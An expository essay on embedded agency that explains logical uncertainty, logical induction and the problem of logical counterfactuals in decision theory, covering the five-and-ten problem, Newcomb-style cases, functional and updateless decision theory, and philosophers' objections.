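# Logical uncertainty in embedded agency and the problem of logical counterfactuals

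## What is an embedded agent, and where does logical uncertainty come in?

An embedded agent is part of, and smaller than, the environment it reasons about and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any computer program that runs on hardware in the world it acts on. Most formal theories of rational choice instead describe a reasoner that stands outside its problem, knows every consequence of its beliefs, and affects the world only through a fixed set of moves. Research on embedded agency is about how these theories have to change when the agent is part of its environment. Two of the problems involve logic. An embedded agent has too little computing power to work out every consequence of its beliefs, so it needs a way to be uncertain about logical and mathematical facts (logical uncertainty). To weigh its options, it also has to consider what would happen if its own program gave an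 output that, as a matter of logic, the program does not give (a logical counterfactual).

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) brought these and many related problems under one heading. It is an informal survey of open problems and contains few theorems of its own. Demski and Garrabrant both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, that studies the theory of safe artificial intelligence. They first published the text as a series of illustrated posts in October and November 2018, followed by a paper version in early 2019. They substantially expanded all versions in August 2020.

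### Alexei, Emmy and AIXI

The survey opens with two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He interacts with the game only by seeing the screen and pressing buttons, so to him it is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure only about which game he is playing, because he always knows how a given game would respond to given button presses. He does not have to think about himself, since he is not part of the game.

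Emmy lives in the world she wants to change. She has no function to feed inputs into, and her choice is one more fact about her environment. She will take only one action, so it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she does not take. Her model of the world has to fit inside her head, which is a small part of that world. The world may also contain copies of her, or other agents who predict her. She is made of parts that she can alter and that can work against each other.

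Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic. Their model of such an agent is AIXI, an idealised reasoner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined mathematically. AIXI takes turns with its environment, sending an action and receiving an observation and a reward. It begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, each written as a program, and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It drops the programs that conflict with what it has observed, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain, taking future actions and observations into account. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any of the computable environments it considers.

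AIXI's guarantees also depend on its size. As a predictor, it does almost as well as any computable predictor, with a total shortfall that never exceeds a constant set by that predictor's initial weight. The known results about the quality of its *actions* also assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An agent smaller than its world cannot store that world in full detail. It might still store a short description of the world, such as the true laws of physics and the initial conditions, but it would not know all the consequences of that description.

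### Where the two problems sit

From the differences between Alexei and Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant derive four subproblems.

| Subproblem | What it asks | Some of the open problems under it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How to choose when the world is not a function of one's action | Logical counterfactuals; copies and predictors of the agent; logical updatelessness |
| Embedded world-models | How to model a world larger than oneself | Logical uncertainty; models at several levels of detail; locating oneself in one's own model |
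| Robust delegation | How to build a more capable successor that keeps to one's goals | Trust in a smarter agent; targets that stop tracking what one wants once an agent optimises them hard |
| Subsystem alignment | How to keep one's parts from working against the whole | Search processes that turn up new optimisers with goals of their own |

Logical uncertainty is thus part of the question of how to *think* as an embedded agent, and logical counterfactuals are part of how to *act* as one. The standard example of the trouble with logical counterfactuals is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can prove theorems about its own program takes five dollars when it could have had ten. Decision theory also includes logical updatelessness, which means choosing as if one had not yet learned certain mathematical facts. It arises from updateless decision theory, a proposal to follow whatever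 policy looked best before any observations were made.

The list reworks an older one from MIRI's research agenda. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) grouped four topics under "highly reliable agent designs": realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. Although it listed logical uncertainty and decision theory separately, it said that a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty seemed necessary for a satisfactory theory of counterfactuals. Demski and Garrabrant kept most of the problems but presented them as puzzles about what agency is, rather than as things it would be useful to know for aligning AI.

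### Why ordinary probability does not cover it

Someone can know exactly which program a computer runs and still be unsure what it will print. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates two reasons for this. The person may not know the input, because it depends on a coin toss that they did not see. Or they may know everything about the set-up but lack the time to work out the answer, for example if the program computes whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even. They can resolve the first kind of uncertainty only by looking at the coin, but they can resolve the second by reasoning alone.

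Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with a box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a complicated device that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory lets a reasoner be uncertain about which machine is in the box, but it doesn't allow for a reasoner that knows which machine it is and is still uncertain where the ball will come out. The agent that knows the laws of physics and the initial conditions is the extreme case of such a reasoner, since it could be certain which universe it is in without knowing most of what happens there.

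The obstacle is the law of probability that if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the law must then be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation. Someone who has not computed the digit therefore cannot give φ the sensible probability of about 10% without breaking the law. Probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

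Logical uncertainty also affects empirical reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner tests a hypothesis by comparing its predictions with what happened. If the reasoner cannot work out those predictions, it does not know how strongly the outcome supports the hypothesis.

One could suspend the law until somebody has proved that A implies B. Philosophers have proposed versions of this since the 1960s, but it leaves open what the probabilities should be in the meantime. Demski and Garrabrant argue from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that the problem is deeper. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted, and no computable procedure can settle all of them without contradiction. The same limit holds for probabilities. If a computable distribution gave every theorem probability 1 and respected all logical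 relations, one could go through the sentences in order, each time adopting the sentence or its negation, whichever kept a good share of the remaining probability. This would be a computable way to settle every sentence without contradiction, which cannot exist.

The designer of a reasoner therefore has to choose between a distribution that no computer can calculate and one that is inconsistent with the theory. According to Demski and Garrabrant, one cannot fix an inconsistent prior by updating it on each theorem as it is proved. The problem is again realizability. Since no computable distribution agrees with all the consequences of the theory, the prior contains no correct hypothesis, and the usual guarantee that Bayesian updating converges on the truth doesn't apply. As true theorems come in, they write, beliefs "wildly oscillate rather than approaching reasonable estimates". They don't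 prove this, and they allow an exception where one restricts the domain and crafts a sensible prior, so the claim is best read as a warning about the general method.

### Logical induction

Mathematicians often hold reasonable opinions about unproved statements, so some standard for doing it well ought to exist. The classical standard for probabilities is immunity to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are certain to lose money. This is too strict for a limited reasoner, because a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can construct such a set of bets. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the standard but restrict which bookmakers the reasoner must be immune to.

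In the set-up of "Logical Induction", a reasoner announces a price Pₙ(φ) between $0 and $1 on each day n for every sentence φ of a formal language. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50%. A deductive process runs in the background: a slow theorem prover whose list of established sentences grows daily. On day n the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. A trader is a rule that produces a strategy for buying and selling shares each day. It is efficiently computable if it produces the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

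A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent, by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", with what the process has proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of these values over all days is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

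A market that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail, because a trader could exploit it by buying one share a day. The trader would risk only a finite sum before the theorem prover proved the sentence, and from then on each 50-cent share would be worth a dollar.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The bundle costs $5. Once the prover has listed "φ or ψ", the bundle is worth at least $10 under every truth assignment not yet ruled out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty, highlights that traders can profit this way. If shares paid out only on proof, the market would estimate whether a sentence is provable. Because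 shares are instead valued across the remaining assignments, unprovable sentences can keep a positive probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their construction merges more and more traders into one as the days pass, and for any single trader there are prices at which it does not trade. These prices exist because the definition requires traders to respond continuously to prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between. Without this requirement, a sentence such as "my price in this market is below 50 cents" could break the construction, since any price below 50 cents makes it true and any other price makes it false. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave no price at which the market clears.

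The proof of each guarantee shows that a market without the guaranteed property would let some trader make unlimited profit. For example, prices must converge, because if the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and climbing above 60, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying low and selling high. The criterion therefore rules out the endless oscillation that threatens the Bayesian approach.

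A second guarantee is that a logical inductor learns some patterns before each case is proved. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no proof covers all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is quick to write down but may take ages to verify. The inductor's price for the nth such sentence on day n still tends to $1, however long the proofs take. If no efficient method can predict a sequence of distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10 cents until the prover determines the digit.

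Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements, mostly from earlier literature. They designed their algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more followed. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something real about reasoning with limited deduction, but much weaker evidence that the method is usable. The guarantees hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, adds that the mechanism by which a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". One of the requirements that Garrabrant and colleagues left unsettled in 2016 was to give reasonable answers to questions about contradictory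 states of affairs, as logical counterfactuals require.

### How the subproblems depend on one another

Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating their four subproblems as separate, and the problem of trusting a smarter successor shows why. Suppose an agent is considering building a more capable agent, or continuing to learn until it becomes one. It wants good reason to be confident that the later agent will pursue the same goals. It can't calculate what the later agent will do, because if it could, the later agent would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call the reasoning it needs Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. People do something similar when they plan a route through a new city and leave the individual steps to their future selves.

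Trusting a successor without knowing which policy it will follow is classed as a problem of delegation, but the problem cannot be stated for a logically omniscient agent, which could not know that its successor will act rationally without also knowing the successor's policy. Formal proof does not solve the problem. By results of Gödel and the logician Martin Löb, an agent that trusts its successor because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves ends up with an inconsistent system. Logical inductors do somewhat better, since they learn to trust their own future beliefs over their present ones, but this does not show whether a different agent will keep the same goals.

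Updateless decision theory adds another difficulty because it requires the agent's earlier, smaller self to choose a reaction to every possible observation. With ten actions and twenty possible observations, there are 10²⁰ policies to compare.

Logical uncertainty and logical counterfactuals are connected through the agent's knowledge of itself. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code knows what it will do before it has weighed the alternatives, so every other action is logically impossible. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the problem of counterfactuals remains even without omniscience, because an agent with limited powers of deduction can still find out what it is going to do. It then faces the same problem of evaluating actions it knows it will not take.

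## Why would a decision theory need logical counterfactuals?

A choice between two banknotes is enough to show what goes wrong when an agent evaluates an action it knows it will not take.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and is certain that it will take the five. Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it took that action. The probability of outcome B given action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If A is taking the ten, both probabilities are zero, so the agent gets 0/0 and has no estimate for that action.

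An agent could rely on proofs instead. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that has its own source code and that of its surroundings, a program U that pays 10 if the agent outputs 10 and 5 if it outputs 5. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent outputs 5 then U pays x, and if the agent outputs 10 then U pays y", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. Given enough time to search, it always finds such a proof and outputs 5, although one would expect it to find none and output 10.

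The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P. In this case, P is the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, the payoff is 5, and if it outputs 10, the payoff is 0".

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent eventually finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it outputs 5.
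3. U then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not output 10. In classical logic an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever follows, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Hence, if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs, so the agent's proof system can prove this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

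The agent turns down the ten because it has proved "if I take the ten, I get nothing", and that sentence is true only because the agent turns down the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They use the more general term "spurious counterfactual" for a mistakenly low estimate of an action's value that goes uncorrected because the agent then never takes the action. Further thought won't help, since the agent has made no logical error and everything it has concluded is true. The problem is that it uses material implication to represent what would happen if it took an action.

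Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, first pointed out this danger, according to Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. Slepnev's own example is an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks that it is valid and acts on it. A malicious supplier can give the agent a valid but spurious proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program treats the two actions differently, since it takes the five only if it finds a proof and otherwise takes the ten by default. An agent that looked for any proof about both actions, shortest first, would take the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But it is short only because U is simple. If someone rewrites U to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent finds the spurious one first.

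### Why uncertainty does not repair it

The common reply that no real agent is certain of its own action, since hardware can fail, does not block the Löb argument. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still have the usual trouble within that 95%. Uncertainty removes the 0/0, but the number that replaces it can be badly wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give an example in which an agent chooses between $1 and $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and it then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that it almost always takes the $1, and that it would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray struck. It then expects taking the $100 to result in a net loss of $900, so it takes the $1, which keeps its belief accurate. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward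 Idealized Decision Theory*, had used a similar case to make the same diagnosis, which is that conditioning on an action changes the agent's beliefs about what caused it, even though those causes have no bearing on what the action would achieve. One possible remedy is to force the agent to try each action at random occasionally, but this has its own difficulties.

Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the possibility that there is no right answer for the agent to find. The answer looks obvious to us because we stand outside the problem, and in stating it we have already separated the agent from the rest of the world. Counterfactuals might then be subjective, something each agent invents. They argue that the puzzle would remain, because people reliably take the ten. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have an absurd idea of what taking the five would involve ("I'd have to be blind!")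 and still choose well, whereas a formal agent with equally absurd ideas about taking the ten gets stuck with the five. This is a good reason to keep looking for whatever people are doing, though it doesn't establish that there is a single correct set of counterfactuals.

### When something else computes the same decision

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it would cause, and it handles the cosmic ray case easily. The agent imagines intervening to set its own action and changes only the effects of that action. Taking the $100 doesn't cause cosmic rays, so a CDT agent takes it. If this method worked in every case, a decision theory would never need to suppose anything logically impossible.

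Causal decision theory (CDT) fails when other parts of the world depend on the same decision without being effects of it. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque box with either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has filled the opaque box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone. A CDT agent reasons that its choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more either way. It takes both, which the predictor has usually foreseen, so it usually leaves with $1,000. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box.

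The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. Two identical deterministic programs each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. If p is the probability that the other program cooperates, a CDT agent values cooperating at 2p and defecting at 2p + 1, so both programs defect and get 1 each. This calculation includes cases where the identical programs give different outputs, which cannot happen. Cooperators can also do better than defectors when the opponent isn't an exact copy. If the opponent makes the same choice 90% of the time, cooperators average 1.8 and defectors 1.2. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an AI system could find itself in such a dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it.

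EDT does well in both cases, but only because it uses every correlation, including ones it should ignore. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and reliable predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying would be proof of a sound house, so an EDT agent pays, even though the money does nothing about termites. A decision theory therefore has to take account of the link between a decision and a prediction of it while ignoring mere correlations.

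Soares and Fallenstein show that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would repair itself only in part. Before anyone copies it, the agent would rewrite itself to cooperate with its future copies, because doing so would cause them to cooperate. But if a blackmailer already has its original source code, the agent sees no reason to rewrite itself, since nothing it does now can change what that code implies.

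### The undefined term in the formulas

The alternative is to imagine a change in the output of the decision algorithm, wherever in the world that algorithm runs, instead of a change in one physical act. Yudkowsky and Soares call this functional decision theory (FDT). They write the theories as rules for choosing an action a, where V is the value of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed and P is its beliefs:

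EDT: the a that maximises E( V | OBS = x, ACT = a )

CDT: the a that maximises E( V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x )

FDT: the a that maximises E( V | true( FDT(P, x) = a ) )

The operator *do* comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs. It sets one variable and recalculates only the variables downstream of it. The operator *true* is meant to take a mathematical sentence and return the agent's beliefs about a world in which that sentence holds. Here the sentence is that the agent's program outputs a given action, which is logically false for every action except the one the program really outputs. Evaluating *true* for those other actions requires a logical counterfactual, which Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know how to define.

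Yudkowsky and Soares get round this by giving the agent a graph G of logical and causal dependencies. The term then becomes do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ). Given the right graph, the theory does what they want. In Newcomb's problem the prediction and the act both depend on the algorithm, so the agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes one box. The termites don't depend on the algorithm, so the agent ignores the letter. But the theory needs G as an input, and they have no method for constructing it, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

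Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses a whole policy instead of a single action. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, treat FDT as a generalisation of it. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the version of FDT that selects policies:

Q(s) = π\*(s), where π\* is the policy π that maximises Σᵢ U(oᵢ) · P( "Q = π" ▷ oᵢ )

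Q is the agent's algorithm, s is its observation, the oᵢ are the possible outcomes and U is their utility. The agent first finds the best policy, then looks up what that policy prescribes for s. The symbol ▷ stands for "if this were a logical fact, then", and it too lacks a general definition. The defence on Arbital is that philosophers have often taken causal counterfactuals as given in the same way. That is fair when comparing theories on paper, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to write the program. Pearl has explained how to learn a causal graph from observation and experiment, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, but there is no equivalent for logical structure.

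### Two attempts to define it

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein consider the deterministic case, where every alternative to the agent's actual choice is what philosophers call a counterpossible. CDT evaluates alternatives by varying the physical act, which fails against a twin, so they conclude that a full definition of a good decision needs some account of counterpossibles.

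A first attempt uses a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows to everything that runs it. Drawing the graph requires recognising the algorithm in a mass of physical detail, perhaps in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph needs one node for the algorithm and another for chance, which is harder to work out than spotting perfect copies. It is also unclear how far a change to the algorithm's node should spread. The graph gives no rule for algorithms that never refer to the agent's own but still correlate with it, such as those of other agents who have a rough idea of how it behaves.

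The second attempt uses proofs instead of a graph. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, through the actions. It returns the first action a for which Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent outputs a, the outcome is o". Against a twin, it finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates. The proofs locate every copy of the agent. This search order also gets the five-and-ten problem right, since the procedure looks for a way to get 10 before it considers anything lower.

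But the procedure can go wrong when it evaluates other programs. Take a program that always outputs Low, in a world where High, Medium and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't output Medium, so it also proves "if it outputs Medium, the payoff is 3". If the procedure checks Medium before High, it names Medium as the program's best action. The procedure can't make this mistake about itself. If arithmetic proved that the procedure would not take some action, it would also prove that the action led to the best outcome. The procedure would then have to take that action, contradicting the proof, or take another action that also provably led to the best outcome. This protection comes from self-reference, not from a sound account of what a program could have done.

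The procedure also needs an oracle that can tell whether a proof exists, which Soares and Fallenstein accept because they intend a definition, not a usable program. The agent can also lose to a less capable opponent. In a game they take from Slepnev, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10 and receive that many dollars if the numbers sum to 10 or less. A human who has heard that the agent is a superb predictor writes 9, and the agent foresees this and writes 1. In a world with chance events, there may also be no proof of any particular outcome. The agent then needs expected values conditional on outputs it does not give, which brings back the problem of dividing zero by zero.

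### What choosing a policy gains

Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show the advantage of policies. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best to state his true belief. They play once, and Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks.

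Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob's probability p that it is high is 0, and she loses nothing. If she keeps it hidden, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents. Once she has seen the card, showing it looks better. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar when she draws one. Before the draw, her expected loss is 50 cents if she shows low cards and 25 cents if she never shows a card. A UDT agent follows the policy that looked better before the draw, so it keeps the low card hidden.

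An agent that selects policies can always imitate one that acts on its latest information, but not vice versa. Soares and Fallenstein point out that selecting policies still does not replace logical counterfactuals. A version of CDT that selects policies would still pay the blackmailer who holds its original code, because it would treat the blackmailer's prediction as independent of its choice.

### Objections from philosophers

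The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. An FDT agent refuses, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since the agent has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He accepts that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. They may do better over a lifetime because they are blackmailed less often, but among agents who are blackmailed, those who follow CDT do better. To build an agent that resists blackmail, he would give a CDT agent some pride or concern for others.

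Schwarz's technical objection is that FDT requires an agent to suppose something logically false. To consider taking both boxes, the agent must suppose that FDT recommends this, when in fact it recommends taking one. When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof by contradiction, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. The opaque box would therefore be empty and also contain a million dollars. The agent's revised beliefs also wouldn't form an ordinary probability distribution, because the agent would be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while denying one of their consequences. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose something merely contingent instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box".

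Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function. They reply that the predictor studied the function the agent really has, so one must still imagine *that* function behaving differently. This reply is strong for an agent that knows its own source code, but weaker for a person, who doesn't. They are more optimistic about the general worry than their argument allows. They call the difficulty technical and note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false, but those mathematicians don't yet know the answer, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem does. Soares and Fallenstein give better support for this optimism in a footnote. They note that we can picture how internet security would collapse if P equalled NP (if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and that the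 picture would seem just as sound after a proof that P does not equal NP. This is evidence that people can reason this way, but it doesn't explain how.

MacAskill (2019) argues against FDT's advice in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with an example called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left only because she predicted the agent would take Right, and she left a note explaining this. An FDT agent takes Left. MacAskill holds that an agent who is certain of the payoffs should take the larger one.

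Demski replied in the comments that one should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone looks in the boxes. By those probabilities, taking Left is free except for a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while taking Right always costs $100. Left is therefore better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter granted that Bomb has force for people, who may care specially about the self that is looking at the bomb. UDT cannot represent this preference, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking any one person in them as "me".

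MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical thing runs. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It may compute different sums, or the same sums in a different notation, and the hardware doesn't settle which. If so, the hardware also doesn't settle whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and hence what an FDT agent should do. Until someone explains the counterfactuals, he writes, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski answers, correctly, that EDT also has problems with agents that can prove too much about their own actions, but this doesn't explain the counterfactuals that FDT needs.

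Some philosophers would reconcile the theories by saying that they answer different questions, since CDT and EDT assess acts while UDT assesses policies. MacAskill, for example, suggests that it can be right to defect even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates. Demski argued against this view in February 2026. He holds that, besides a set of beliefs and a list of options, a decision problem must include a way of putting an agent into the situation, so that one can insert different decision procedures and compare the results. He also holds that the information an agent receives in the problem should match what then happens to agents of that kind.

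Some textbook cases fail this test. In one, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT agents all smoke, so among them smoking can't be a sign of the lesion, and the story's statistics are false for them. A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes passes the test, and in it agents who leave the $1,000 do better on average. Demski adds that an agent is a set of decisions with a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't make those decisions work against one another.

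He concedes that his test can take a stricter form, which rules out predictors who ask what an agent would do on seeing something that never occurs, and that this form favours agents that update on what they see. He also concedes that UDT needs a prior that the problem doesn't supply, whereas CDT and EDT work from the agent's present beliefs (with causal information added for CDT). He leaves open what that prior should be for a real agent, including which mathematical truths it should already contain.

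## Does logical induction solve the problem of logical counterfactuals?

A logical inductor is a market whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit without limit. It puts a price on every sentence about what a program outputs, including the program of the agent that consults it. The agent could therefore try to fill in the undefined term in UDT with its expected payoff conditional on "my program outputs a", as EDT would. Since the agent is still uncertain about its output, it would not be conditioning on a sentence it knows to be false. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, described two ways this fails. Later work has made progress on both problems but solved neither.

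### Bets that never settle

Garrabrant turns the five-and-ten problem into a series of decisions. On day n the agent outputs Aₙ, which is 5 or 10, and the payoff is Uₙ = Aₙ/10. The agent follows this rule, where Eₙ is the expectation given by the day's prices:

Aₙ = 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 5) > Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = 10); otherwise Aₙ = 10

We can't prove in general that the agent ends up taking the ten, because with some logical inductors it ends up taking the five every time.

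You can build one by giving a single trader most of the money at the start. The trader buys and sells conditional contracts, which are void if their condition is false. It uses its wealth to hold the expected payoff of the five at about 0.5 and that of the ten at about 0, so the agent takes the five. The trader's bets about the five are accurate, and its bets about the ten, though badly wrong, are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, and none can profit from correcting the estimate for the ten, because the agent never takes the ten. This is a spurious counterfactual that arises without Löb's theorem.

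The example shows only that some logical inductors behave this way. Sam Eisenstat, who worked on the same problems, defended this kind of worst-case analysis in the comments. He wrote that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to work out precisely, and that he expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, though he called that a difficult question. He also explained that making the market give every action some minimum probability before the agent decides wouldn't help, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the ten, however likely the market thought that was.

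Eisenstat pointed out that an inductor gets this case right if it is modified so that its prices respect the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and it gives probability 1 to whatever the theorem prover has proved so far. "If the agent outputs 10, the payoff is 1" is easy to prove, and once this is proved, no amount of money can hold the expected payoff of taking the ten near zero. But Garrabrant meant the example to stand for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. Eisenstat thought those problems would need new ideas.

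### Why exploring does not repair it

If the trouble is that the agent never takes the ten, one can force it to do so occasionally. Under epsilon-exploration the agent takes each action with some small probability ε. Garrabrant's version puts two clauses ahead of the old rule:

- if Pₙ(Aₙ = 5) < ε, output 5
- if Pₙ(Aₙ = 10) < ε, output 10

Whenever the market assigns too high a probability to the agent avoiding an action, the agent takes that action. The wealthy trader's bets about the ten now sometimes settle, and the agent learns to take the ten on all but a fraction ε of days. But an agent that makes many decisions will eventually explore something disastrous.

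Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. The agent can now take an action because it looks best or because an exploration clause triggered it, and the rest of the world may respond differently in the two cases. For example, suppose a security guard skips one shift in a thousand at random. Nothing goes missing on those nights, because thieves expect the guard to be there. The guard might conclude that guarding is pointless, but if the guard stopped coming to work, thieves would notice and start stealing.

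Garrabrant makes this precise with a payoff that resembles Newcomb's problem:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000

The agent earns slightly more for taking the ten than the five, plus a much larger bonus if its own market predicted that it would take the five. Leaving exploration aside, an agent that reliably takes the five gets 0.105 a day, and one that reliably takes the ten gets 0.01. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore. The prediction is fixed on any given day, so taking the ten earns 0.005 more than taking the five. The agent learns from its explorations that the ten is better and settles on it.

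The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate the agent. If both begin by cooperating, the opponent doesn't predict the agent's random defections, so they earn high payoffs and the agent learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too, but the agent treats the change as unrelated to its own choices.

### No prior to go back to

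A much stronger predictor could foresee explorations as well. Trying the five would then bring the reward, and the agent could learn from it. Garrabrant's other obstacle remains even with such a predictor. Suppose the agent knows a random bit bₙ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the predictor will learn only much later. The payoff is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ · 100 · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000

where Qₙ gives the predictor's probabilities. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that it would have taken the five on seeing a 0. The best policy is to take the five on a 0 and the ten on a 1, which averages 0.0575 a day. An agent that acts on what it knows never does this. If the bit is 0, there is no reward to be had and the ten pays more. If the bit is 1, the ten again pays more, and the agent can no longer affect what it would have done on a 0. It takes the ten every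 time and averages 0.01.

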